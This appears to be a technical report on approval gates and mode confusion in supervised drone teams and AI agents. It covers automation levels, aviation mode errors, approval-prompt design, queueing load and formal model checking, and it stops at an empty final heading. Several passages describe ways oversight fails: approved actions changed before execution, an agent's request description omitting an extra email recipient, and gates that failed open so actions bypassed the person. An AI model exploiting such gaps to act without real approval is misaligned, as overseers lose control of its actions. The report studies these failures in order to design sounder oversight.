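# Human approval of plans in autonomous multi-agent systems, and mode confusion between operator and controller

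## What approval gates and mode confusion are

An approval gate is a point at which an automated system must wait for a person's consent before continuing. Designers build them into systems where one person, the operator, supervises several drones, vehicles or software agents at once. A program called the team controller assigns tasks to the agents and revises the assignments as events unfold, and the operator can approve, reject or stop its actions. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call this human supervisory control, in which a person only intermittently receives feedback from a computer and gives it commands while the computer runs the task. An approval gate preserves the operator's control only while the plan the operator has in mind matches the one in the software.

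An invented example shows how the operator's understanding of the plan can come to differ from the plan the controller is following. An operator has three drones, A, B and C, to search for a missing hiker. The team controller proposes plan 1, which sends A to the north sector, B to the middle and C to the south. Plan 1 waits at an approval gate until the operator has read and approved it. Some minutes into the search, drone B's motor fails. The middle sector matters most because the hiker's phone last made contact there, so the team controller switches to plan 2, which sends A to the middle, keeps C in the south and leaves the north for later. Replacing or repairing a plan during execution is called replanning. The gate covered only the first plan, so plan 2 starts without anyone's approval. A notice appears on the operator's screen, but the operator misses it while on the radio with a ground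 party, who have just walked the whole north sector and found nothing. The operator then orders drone A to abandon its sector and return to recharge, which would make sense under plan 1.

That command saves battery with no downside under plan 1, but under plan 2 it pulls the only drone off the sector where the hiker probably is. The command is valid under either plan, so no check rejects it. The operator did approve a plan, but that plan had stopped running. This report uses "plan mismatch" for cases where the operator and the team controller differ on which plan is current or what it contains.

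### Levels of supervisory control

How much say the operator has depends largely on what the software does while the operator is silent. The usual measure is a list of ten levels of automation that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. In the version reprinted in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods), the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 8 it acts and then informs the operator only if asked, and at level 9 it determines whether to inform the operator at all. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator.

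Most arguments about gates concern the levels in between. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. When drone B fails, plan 2 appears on the screen, but drone A does not turn towards the middle sector until the operator presses the button. If the operator is on a radio call and doesn't answer, A and C keep flying plan 1, and the middle sector goes unsearched until the call ends. Level 5 therefore can delay a new plan, and it adds another demand on the operator's attention each time the plan changes.

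At level 6, the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto a plan and then acts. Plan 2, for example, might appear with a thirty-second countdown. The operator can stop it during that time, but if they are still on the radio when the countdown ends, the computer carries out a plan they may not have seen.

At level 7, the computer acts without waiting for approval and then always informs the supervisor, unlike at levels 8 and 9. The operator can still halt or reverse plan 2, but only after drone A has left the north. Nothing at this level ensures that anyone reads the notice.

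Level 5 is management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the operator has agreed. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator intervenes. Writers are less consistent about whether level 7 also counts as management by exception, but it clearly does in the older, business sense of the phrase. Dekker and Woods trace that sense back more than a century, to writers such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive condensed reports with the exceptions to past averages already marked. A supervisor at level 7 manages by exception in this way, but cannot prevent the first action.

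The Patriot air-defence missile system offers both arrangements. According to Cummings and colleagues, its semi-automatic mode requires an operator to approve each launch, while its automatic mode gives the operator roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They add that crews typically left the system in automatic mode. Whether an approval gate exists can thus depend on a setting, and an operator can be wrong about which setting is active. This mistake is dangerous because an operator who believes the system is at level 5 expects that doing nothing will prevent a launch, when at level 6 it allows one.

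It also follows that a level describes a single decision, not a whole system. The search team in the example ran at level 5 for its first plan and at level 7 for the replacement, and each choice was reasonable on its own. The problem arose because the operator still expected an approval gate in a part of the mission that had none.

Dekker and Woods's more basic complaint about the list is that it doesn't help the supervisor decide when to step in. They distinguish an anomaly, which is unexpected behaviour of the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is handling it badly or soon will be. Drone B's failure is an anomaly. Whether it is also an exception depends on how good plan 2 is, and the operator cannot judge that without knowing that plan 2 exists. Even a supervisor who knows about the plan has less time to act the longer they wait for evidence.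 Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the process control was doing and did not know how their own actions would interfere with its automatic corrections. They often left problems to grow. Management by exception requires an operator whom the system has left out of the details to get a good picture of the current plan at short notice, even though it looks like the less demanding arrangement.

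### Mode, mode confusion and automation surprise

Aviation researchers encountered the same difficulty earlier, with one aircraft and one autopilot. Rushby (2002) defines the main terms in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, a paper on finding such problems by computer search. Designers often divide a complex system into modes, such as cruise, initial descent and landing, and the system can behave quite differently in each. Mode confusion arises when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect. Both involve the operator's mental model, the picture of the system that the operator uses to predict what it will do next.

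Mode confusion is a common cause of automation surprises, but either can occur without the other. An operator who knows the current mode can still be surprised after misjudging what the system does in it. Mode confusion may also produce no surprise for a long time if the assumed and actual modes lead to the same behaviour. In the example, a drone flying over the north sector looks the same under plan 1 as it does in the first seconds of plan 2.

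In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993), who also tested airline pilots in a simulator, describe the mode error that tends to follow. A user makes a mode error by carrying out an intention in the way that suits one mode while the device is in another. For this to happen, the user must lose track of the mode, and the same input must mean different things in different modes. In one of their cases, pilots use a cockpit display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on the active mode. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to mix up when spoken, but they look almost the same on the display. The operator's command to drone A fits this pattern because the meaning of "your sector" has changed.

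Early research on mode error dealt with devices such as word processors, which change state only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods argue that this work no longer covered cockpit automation, because a flight management system (the computer that flies a programmed route) can also change modes by itself. For instance, it may do so when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore come to harm by failing to act, whereas a mode error in a word processor does harm only if the user acts. Pilots need mode awareness, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

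*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* divides mode confusion into misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what the system will do. This division is useful for plans too, because a display that fixes one of these failures may not fix the others. For example, a large "PLAN 2" on the operator's screen identifies the plan but doesn't show where drone A is going.

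### From one autopilot to a team controller

Much of this applies directly to the operator of a drone team, who also gives commands whose effect depends on a hidden state and watches mainly for what he or she expects to see. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from a general scan of the instruments to checking particular indications that confirm their expectations, so they tend to miss anything the automation does beyond what they expect. An operator who has just approved plan 1 likewise has good reason to check only whether the drones are following plan 1.

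In *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, an article on power grids, Cummings and Thornburg treat the automation's current mode as the goals it is trying to achieve. They add that people can also be confused about whether the human or the system is in control. If a mode is a set of goals, then a plan for a team is nearly a mode, and plan mismatch is a kind of mode confusion.

The comparison weakens because there are far more possible plans than autopilot modes. The autopilot systems that Sarter and Woods studied gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, which was enough to cause trouble, but the modes had names and a training course could cover them. Three drones can divide three sectors, one each, in 6 ways, while ten drones can divide ten sectors in 3,628,800. No operator can learn all of these plans beforehand, and no short label can describe what a given plan contains.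 A change affecting one drone can also alter another's work, as when B fails and A's task changes.

There may not be a single current plan. Cummings and Thornburg describe decentralised networks in which each vehicle computes its own best plan and negotiates with nearby vehicles, possibly on limited information, and no plan is optimal for the whole network. For a time after B's failure, drone A could be flying plan 2 while drone C, out of radio contact, still follows plan 1. Which plan is current would then depend on which drone is meant.

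Team controllers resemble autopilots most clearly in that both can change what they are doing without a command, though they differ in degree. An autopilot's flight computer switches between named modes at events its designers listed, while a team controller may replan at almost any event in the field and computes the new plan when that event occurs.

Olson discusses the delay between an entry and its effect. A pilot may type in navigation data before leaving the gate and see the consequence many hours into the flight, when they are less likely to spot a mistake. With a remote team, messages also take time to arrive. Suppose drone B fails at 14:10:00, the team controller switches to plan 2 at 14:10:02, and the notice reaches the operator's console at 14:10:10. A command the operator sends at 14:10:05 is based on plan 1, even if they have read everything on the screen. Neither closer attention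 nor a clearer display can fix this. Approvals have the same problem, since approval of plan 2 may arrive after the team controller has moved on to plan 3.

Sarter and Woods note that a system's state also becomes harder to track when other people can give it inputs without everyone's consent, particularly if experienced users have developed different habits. Olson adds that an aircraft's automation pursues some goals set by its designers and may come to receive others over data links from people and machines on the ground. Pilots may know less about those goals than about the ones they entered themselves. In the search example, drone A could leave the middle sector because a second operator on the next shift reassigned it, a rescue coordinator changed the task list, or a rule built into every drone sent it home on low battery, whatever the plan required.

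### Four kinds of plan mismatch

"Different views of the plan" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The table describes four of them, each using a variant of the three-drone search.

| What the two sides differ about | The operator's view | The team controller's state |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan is current | Plan 1 is running | Plan 2 replaced it when drone B failed |
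| What the plan contains | Plan 2 has drone A search the whole middle sector | Plan 2 covers only the half that A's battery allows |
| Whether it has been approved | Plan 2 is a proposal awaiting an answer | The time for a veto ran out, and plan 2 counts as approved |
| Who may change it | Only the operator can | The rescue coordinator can too |

A difference over a plan's content is easy to overlook because both sides may give the plan the same name. Olson describes flight management computers that delete every altitude restriction stored for the descent when the landing runway changes, on the often correct assumption that a new runway means a new approach. When the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to the restrictions, and the pilots, who did not ask for the deletion, often fail to notice it. Pilots who miss it know which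 flight plan is active but are wrong about what it contains. A version number on the screen would reveal a mismatch over which plan is current, but would reveal this one only if the number also changed with every edit.

Operators can be wrong about approval in either direction. The operator in the table thinks a decision is still open when it has closed. In the reverse case, an operator believes that approving plan 1 also covers the team controller's later changes to it, but the software has stopped to wait for new approval while drone A circles.

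A mismatch about authority can last for hours without any effect, as long as nobody uses that authority. The first time the rescue coordinator edits the task list, it becomes a mismatch about which plan is current or what the plan contains, and the operator has no reason to look for it.

Formal models can prove that a design allows a mismatch, but they cannot show how often people experience one. Hazard analysis traces how several controllers, each with its own picture of the situation, could together cause harm. Simulator experiments measure how often pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators catch a bad plan under conditions the experimenters choose. Accident investigations document real consequences, but only in a small number of cases. Tests and usage data from AI software agents show how people respond when permission requests arrive all day.

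## How approval gates are designed

The gate in the search example covered the first plan but none of its replacements. Its designer made that choice, perhaps without noticing, when deciding what would make the system pause for approval. The designer also had to decide which actions need no approval, what the operator sees, who may answer, what the drones do while they wait, and how long an approval stays valid.

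Most recent writing on these choices concerns AI software agents, which use language models to run commands, edit files or send messages for a user. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, analysed 21 such systems in production use and found that 15 stop for a person's approval while they work. The same choices arise with vehicles, but a coding agent can often wait overnight with little harm, while a drone waiting in the air drains its battery.

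### What triggers the gate

In most of the 15 systems, the operator approves single commands or calls. The operator then knows exactly what will happen next, but sees only a small piece of the work. An operator could approve every turn and altitude change of three drones without learning that none of them was searching the middle sector.

A gate can instead require one approval for a whole plan. Wang and colleagues give the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished change. The person answers fewer questions and can judge how the parts of the plan fit together. However, a plan leaves out detail, and the agent's later steps may depart from it, so plan approval needs a rule about replanning. The system can ask about every new plan, ask only when a new plan differs from the old one by more than some limit, or never ask again, as in the search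 example.

Software can also estimate how dangerous each action is and ask for approval only above a threshold. RTBAS, a research design of this kind, blocked every attack in its developers' tests and lost 2% of its usefulness, but Wang and colleagues found no production system that had adopted it. The weakness of this approach is that if the software rates a dangerous action as safe, it doesn't ask the operator, who then has no sign that approval was needed.

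Other gates are tied to a place or a time. Some coding agents run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage, and ask for approval only before reaching outside it. For a drone, the gate might be the edge of an airfield's airspace, or the last minute at which it still has enough battery to return home. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review that also draws on Jarmak's own systems, advises placing checkpoints where a person can still change the outcome, because a checkpoint after an irreversible step can only document the result. For the search team, approval at launch comes too early to judge plan 2, and approval when drone A reaches the middle sector comes after A has used battery power to get there.

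Designers can combine triggers. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI lists four: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries the user has set.

### Sorting actions into deny, allow and ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the usual way to limit the number of questions put to the operator. The software checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sends whatever is left to a person. Because the bans are checked first, a permission can never override one. A search team might forbid flight over the motorway, permit small changes of altitude, and ask about everything else. If the designer forgets a case, the operator gets an unnecessary question, which is much better than an action going unreviewed.

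To decide which list an action belongs on, Huang and Zhou grade it by whether anyone can undo it and by how much damage it does if it is wrong. The two come apart quite often:

| | Little damage if wrong | Much damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Photograph a field a second time | Take drone A off the middle sector |
| **Hard to undo** | Drop a coloured marker | Drop the only medical kit |

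Sorting actions into too few grades leaves safe actions requiring approval, but if there are too many grades, somebody has to maintain the classification, and it introduces errors of its own. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use an automated check for part of this sorting.

For vehicles, the grades also change with time. An order that takes drone A off its sector is easy to undo in the first minute. Ten minutes later, A may lack the battery to go back, and the same order belongs in the bottom row. A fixed table of action types doesn't account for this change, so the software has to grade each action using the vehicle's current state.

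### What the request shows

Approval prompts in the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed vary widely in how much information they give. Some ask whether to allow an action and give almost no context. Others print the raw command, add a reason why it might be risky, show a before-and-after view of a changed file, or summarise a plan. Prompts for file changes and whole plans show the most, while the single-command prompts that make up most of daily use show the least.

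When the team controller replans, the display should show both the changes and the resulting assignment. A list of changes alone (drone A moves from north to middle, drone B is out, and the north is left until later) is quick to read, but an operator who misremembers the old plan will apply the changes to the wrong starting point.

Jarmak asks that every request include the outcome at stake, a question that a person can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation, and the reason the system cannot decide for itself. The last item is easy to leave out and may be the most useful. In the search example, the controller had no information showing that a ground party had just walked the north sector. If the request had mentioned this gap ("no information on ground searches"), the operator would have known which fact to supply.

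It also matters which program writes the approval request. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent also addressed the email to someone else. All 15 models approved the request when it carried the agent's own description, which left out the second address. All 15 refused when separate software generated the request from the email's actual fields. Across a wider set of bad requests, the same change raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also rejected 16% of similar-looking harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Even an attentive operator cannot catch details that the screen doesn't show, but the study included no human approvers, so it offers little evidence about how a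 tired operator would perform.

Jarmak cites two sets of experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues found across five experiments that people check the advice more when checking takes little effort or the stakes are high. Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, tested displays that make people think for themselves before they accept advice. These displays reduced overreliance where explanations had failed to. An approval gate could use the same approach by asking the operator "Which sector will nobody search?" before it accepts a yes. The question would add seconds to every answer, a delay that matters a great deal with twelve vehicles.

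The response options need as much thought as the text. Many systems offer only yes or no, but LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject. Rejection alone works badly for a replacement plan, because the old plan may no longer be possible. If the operator rejects plan 2, the controller cannot go back to plan 1, which needs drone B. It has to propose a third plan or use a fallback the designer chose earlier, and the operator should know which before rejecting plan 2.

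### Who may answer

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish three parties that a phrase like "human approval" conflates. One grants authority, another operates the system and approves on the first party's behalf, and others live with the consequences. In the search, these might be the rescue service, the drone operator, and the hiker together with anyone living under the flight path. The operator can only pass on authority that the service has, so the operator's approval doesn't authorize a flight over a prison if the service has no right to fly there.

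The person who answers also needs power over the result. Jarmak requires that they can reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let it resume, and notes that naming somebody without such powers "assigns accountability without control". If two people may answer, the designer needs a rule for disagreements. If the rescue coordinator approves plan 2 while the operator is still reading it, the operator's screen has to show that the question has closed, or the gate will create a plan mismatch.

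### What happens when nobody answers

The software can wait (management by consent), go ahead after a countdown (management by exception), or do something safe. If it waits, the designer must also decide how much of the system should wait. According to Jarmak, if the agent carries on with related work, a rejection may arrive after later steps already depend on the action, but if everything stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that stops only the action in question, gives the agent a reference number for the pending request, and lets it do other tasks until an answer comes. For the search team, drone C could go on searching the south while plan 2 waits, since both plans send it there.

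Designers must choose a safe default before anyone needs it. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, each permission includes a record of the fallback action. A fallback is harder to choose for a drone than for a database. Hovering is safe for a few minutes but then leads to a forced landing, while flying home protects the drone but gives up the search. Whichever the designer picks, the operator must see that the default has taken effect, or they may still believe drone A is waiting for them.

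### How long and how widely an approval holds

An approval can cover one action, a whole session, or all future actions of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that the most common design lets the user save a choice, for example with an "always allow" button. Each click expands the set of permitted actions, and nothing reduces it again.

Kodathala and colleagues describe a narrower kind of standing approval. It covers only actions that match the approved one in every detail, except where the person has explicitly allowed a detail to vary within a limit, and it expires after a set time or number of uses. For example, an operator could approve plan 2 and let the controller move the sector boundaries by up to 200 metres, at most three times in the next half hour. The controller could then make small repairs without further approval, but a plan that dropped the middle sector would have to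 go back through the gate.

Organisations also have to decide when a type of action no longer needs approval. Jarmak would widen an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, based on its record with that class, because hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that it can safely change passwords. One practitioner article proposes a threshold of about 95% of requests approved without changes, though no measurement supports that number. Approval rates from small samples are also imprecise. Nine clean approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 both give 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the first and from 83% to 94% for the second.

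The approval rate can mislead even with plenty of data. If the operator approves every plan, but only after moving one drone away from a power line, the approval rate is 100% even though every plan would have sent a drone at the power line without the operator's change. Jarmak therefore counts changes and later outcomes separately, and keeps some irreversible actions behind the gate permanently, regardless of the approval record.

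### Approval inside a team

In a multi-agent system, either a person or the coordinating software can approve a subordinate agent's plan. In a team of drones, for example, a person who approves every plan keeps full control but soon runs out of time. The coordinating software can approve plans immediately, but its check is weaker than it looks because it assigned the task and uses the same map and reports as the drone. It can detect that a drone's route exceeds its battery, but not that the north sector is already clear if the map and reports don't include that information.

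Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that people write down in advance what the team may do and when it must stop for a human decision. An orchestrator program then assigns tasks and may change which agents take part, but only within those limits. Separate software between the agents checks their interactions against the same rules, so enforcing the limits doesn't depend on the agents following them voluntarily. In the search, the operator would approve the area, the no-fly zones and the order of priority, and the controller would approve each drone's route. Plan 2 changes which sector is left unsearched for now, so it would go to the operator only if someone had listed that choice in advance as a human decision.

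Several agents may also send requests about the same event. When drone B fails, A might request approval to leave the north, C to extend its own sector, and the controller to use plan 2. Kodathala and colleagues list merging duplicate requests and limiting how many can be pending at once among the properties a sound approval system needs. None of the seven agent toolkits in which they could test for a limit on requests had one, and in five of them a single model step could produce 20 requests.

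Merging approval requests is safe when they would have the same effect, but risky when only their wording matches. Drone A over a field and drone C beside a power line may both request "permission to descend to 30 metres", but those requests should not share one button. Requests that depend on each other belong in a single question about the whole plan. Otherwise, the operator might approve A's move to the middle but reject C's larger sector, leaving a plan that nobody proposed and the controller never checked. Independent requests can share a screen but need separate answers.

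### Tying the approval to what runs

Designers need to ensure that the system carries out the action the operator approved, because software can change that action between the request and its execution. A controller may recompute a route while the request is on screen, or a program may restart and rebuild the command from newer data. If the approval is attached only to "the current plan" or to "drone A's request", it will apply to whatever plan or request has that name when the system acts.

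The European payment rules that Kodathala and colleagues take as their model require the code that confirms an online payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

Their own design applies the same idea to any command. Separate software, outside the agent's control, stores the command in a fixed form and computes a digest from it, a short string that changes if any part of the command does. The software draws the approval screen from the stored version. The person's approval refers to the digest, and the software then runs the stored version once. If the agent sends back anything with a different digest, the software does not run it. For plan 2, the stored text would include every drone, boundary and altitude limit, so a plan edited after approval could not run just because it kept the same number.

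Existing toolkits often fail to tie an approval to the approved action. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this link in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval fully to the action, one did so partly, and in four the action could still be changed after the person approved it. In five mechanisms, an approved action ran twice if the program resumed from an earlier saved state, which can happen after an ordinary crash. These results describe the toolkits' documented approval features, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

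Even when an approval is linked to an exact command, conditions can change before the command runs. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the full command when it asks for approval and later resumes from that snapshot, so the command's details cannot change. But suppose the operator takes four minutes to approve plan 2, and by then drone A's battery is too low to cross the middle sector. The system will still carry out the plan, even though it no longer makes sense.

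*Insuring Every Action* describes a system that records, with each command, the facts on which the permission rested. If those facts have changed by the time the command runs, the permission lapses, and the system asks for a new one, falls back to the safe default or passes the case to someone else. The designer has to choose the facts carefully. A battery reading changes every few seconds, so a permission tied to the exact figure would lapse before anyone could use it. A threshold such as "battery above 40%" would work better.

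For vehicles, the link must also extend from the plan to the many small commands that carry it out, and it should run in both directions. If each of the operator's orders carried the number of the plan on their screen, the controller in the search example would have received "return to recharge, under plan 1" while running plan 2. It could have refused the order and shown the operator the new plan. Designers can use a formal model to determine whether such a version check catches every mismatch. Emergency stops should skip the check, since an operator who orders a drone to stop usually wants it to stop whatever the plan is.

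### An audit of one approval queue

An approval gate can look sound in a diagram and still fail to stop any actions. Jarmak reports such a case in the author's own system, where a queue was meant to hold decisions that an agent was not allowed to make. The agent could prepare an action, which was then supposed to wait for a person to decide.

The audit found ways around the queue. Some scripts failed open, carrying on as if there were no gate when a component the gate relied on was missing. The software also assembled commands and passed them on for execution without the gate's required check, which weakened the link between the proposal a person had reviewed and the command that ran. The system could therefore report that it had an approval step while an action bypassed the person. Another of Jarmak's safeguards, which blocked code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, also stopped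 enforcing its rule when one program was missing from the machine.

These two cases show that approval gates can fail because of ordinary faults, without an attacker or a careless reviewer. For the search team, the equivalent would be a controller that treats a lost link to the approval server as permission to proceed. Both cases come from one developer, and Jarmak does not offer them as an estimate of how often gates fail.

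Jarmak proposes testing a gate by breaking it in a contained copy of the system. The tester removes each component in turn and tries rejections, edits, timeouts, outdated approvals and alternative routes to the same action. A rejected action must fail on every route, and an edited action must go back for review if the edit changes its effect.

Jarmak judges the results by four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024 for effective human oversight. The person must be able to stop or change the action, have the evidence to understand it, be free to exercise judgement, and intend to do the job. The queue failed the first condition. Even with perfect software, a queue could fail the third if requests arrived faster than anyone could read them.

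### How many requests one operator can answer

Suppose an operator supervises twelve vehicles. Each vehicle requests approval every 10 minutes on average, and each answer takes 40 seconds. That makes 72 requests an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Operator utilisation, the share of the operator's time spent answering, is 40/50, or 0.8, which seems to leave a fifth of the hour free.

The requests don't arrive evenly, though. The standard single-server queue assumes that they arrive at random and independently of each other, that answer times vary (in the simplest version, they follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few long ones), and that one person takes the requests in order. With utilisation ρ and mean answer time s, the mean wait before an answer begins is

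wait = ρ × s / (1 − ρ) = 0.8 × 40 / 0.2 = 160 seconds.

A vehicle therefore waits 2 minutes and 40 seconds on average before the operator even starts on its request, and another 40 seconds for the answer. The term 1 − ρ in the denominator makes the wait climb steeply as the spare time runs out:

| Vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 | 27 seconds |
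| 9 | 0.60 | 60 seconds |
| 12 | 0.80 | 160 seconds |
| 13 | 0.87 | 260 seconds |
| 14 | 0.93 | 560 seconds |
| 15 | 1.00 | no limit |

A 25% rise in requests, whether because three vehicles are added or because the same twelve send requests more often, brings utilisation to 1, and the queue then grows without limit. Including the question "Which sector will nobody search?" in every request would have the same effect, because it adds ten seconds to each answer. The queue would also grow without limit if the operator spent twelve minutes an hour on the radio.

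Some of these assumptions overstate the delay. If every answer took exactly 40 seconds, the mean wait at twelve vehicles would halve to 80 seconds. The formula also assumes that vehicles keep producing requests while earlier ones wait. If each vehicle instead stops and sends no more requests until it has an answer, the queue can never hold more than twelve. With an average of 10 minutes of work between an answer and the next request, the mean wait then falls to about 55 seconds at twelve vehicles and is about 92 seconds at fifteen. The queue no longer grows without limit at fifteen vehicles, but each vehicle is stopped for roughly 18% of the time. Letting agents do other work while a request is pending, as *Agent-First Tool API* does, avoids that idle time but allows the queue to grow without limit again.

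The assumption that requests arrive independently errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating peak demand. In an emergency, one event can cause every vehicle to send a request at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis with a backlog of requests. The average request rate over a quiet hour doesn't predict such a surge.

Merging requests helps if it saves reading time. If the software combines requests in pairs and each pair takes 60 seconds to answer instead of 80, utilisation drops to 0.6 and the mean wait drops to 90 seconds, not counting the time the first request in each pair waits for the second.

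Jarmak recommends calculating the reviewer's workload before setting the threshold for asking a person to approve an action. If the agents take 5,000 actions an hour, a rule that sends only 2% of them to a person produces 100 requests an hour. At 40 seconds each, that is more than one person can answer.

### Where the demand for gates comes from

Some approval gates are required by law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means. Most of the article therefore concerns the power to intervene, which management by exception also provides. The article requires an approval gate only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their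 faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as a Patriot missile battery.

An amendment postponed these duties when it came into force on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

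In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight that the policies prescribe. He also argued that the policies do harm, because human approval makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to somebody with little control over it. Green argued that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works.

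Jarmak accepts the burden of proof but limits Green's conclusion about people to cases where the reviewer cannot verify the proposal. A programmer who reviews a code change can read the exact difference, run the tests, look up the history and delay the change for a day, whereas the reviewers Green had in mind often lacked any such means of checking. On this view, each gate needs to be tested in its own setting.

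Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, arguing that human participation is indispensable, partly because some of the information needed for a decision exists only in the user's head. They also cite industry practice as evidence, since 15 of the 21 systems ask for approval and none relies on a model alone to judge what the user intended. The first argument is stronger, and the ground party's report about the north sector illustrates it. Adoption is weaker evidence because a company may ship a gate to meet customers' expectations or to shift responsibility to the user, which is Green's complaint. Wang and colleagues themselves describe current approval prompts as badly designed and tiring.

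Green's test would require the rescue service to show, before the search team's first flight, that an operator notices when a new plan leaves the wrong sector unsearched. The operator would have to do this while handling twelve drones and a radio, with 40 seconds per request.

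## Formal models that compare the operator's view with the controller's

Before testing a gate on people, a designer can check whether its rules allow a plan mismatch. Rushby showed how to do this for autopilots. The analyst describes the real system as a state machine, which lists the states the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another, and then writes a second state machine for the operator's mental model. A program called a model checker runs both machines on the same events, trying every possible order until their states no longer match or there are no new states to explore. If it finds a mismatch, it prints the events that led there.

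Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real operators than a state machine does, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The model checker covers all of them, but it uses a much simpler model of the pilot.

### The MD-88 altitude case

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. It is one of five cases from the study in which an aircraft strayed from its altitude.

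Air traffic control cleared the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function so that the aircraft would level off there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot started the levelling-off manoeuvre and, as designed, disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel. This cancelled the manoeuvre, whereas earlier in the climb it would only have changed the rate of climb. With the capture function disarmed, the autopilot would no longer level off at 5,000 feet, and the only sign of this was a small display window that went blank. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm"), and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

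Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, which has four values: climb at a set vertical speed, climb at a set airspeed, capture (the levelling-off manoeuvre) and hold. The other records whether the capture function is armed. The pilot's mental model needs only one variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
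|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or hold (three rules) | Pitch mode takes that value | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Armed switches on or off | Expectation switches on or off |
| Aircraft nears the set altitude | If armed, pitch mode becomes capture and armed switches off | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the set altitude | If armed or in capture, pitch mode becomes hold and armed switches off | Expectation switches off |

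The analyst also has to state what agreement means. Rushby uses an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state:

pilot expects to level off = (armed, or pitch mode is capture)

In 0.24 seconds, the model checker found a three-step sequence that violates this condition, the same sequence as in the simulator. The pilot presses the capture button, so the function is armed and the pilot expects to level off. The aircraft nears the altitude, which disarms the function, but the condition still holds because the pitch mode is now capture. The pilot then selects vertical speed, which leaves the autopilot neither armed nor in capture while the pilot still expects to level off.

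Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, suggested keeping the function armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Rushby tested their repair with the model checker and found a new disagreement, because selecting hold now disarmed the function without the pilot expecting it. He undid that part of the repair and found a third disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off manoeuvre, the function disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway. The two machines agreed in all seven states they could reach only after Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during the manoeuvre.

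Rushby does not claim that these rules match the real MD-88. They also allow impossible flights, such as reaching an altitude without first nearing it. These extra flights can cause false alarms, but they can't make the search miss a disagreement of this kind, because it still covers every possible flight.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. The repaired design then failed in many ways. Rushby next added a cockpit light showing whether the function was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but never immediately after one, when a mistake about the pilot's own command matters most.

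### A version check for the drone search

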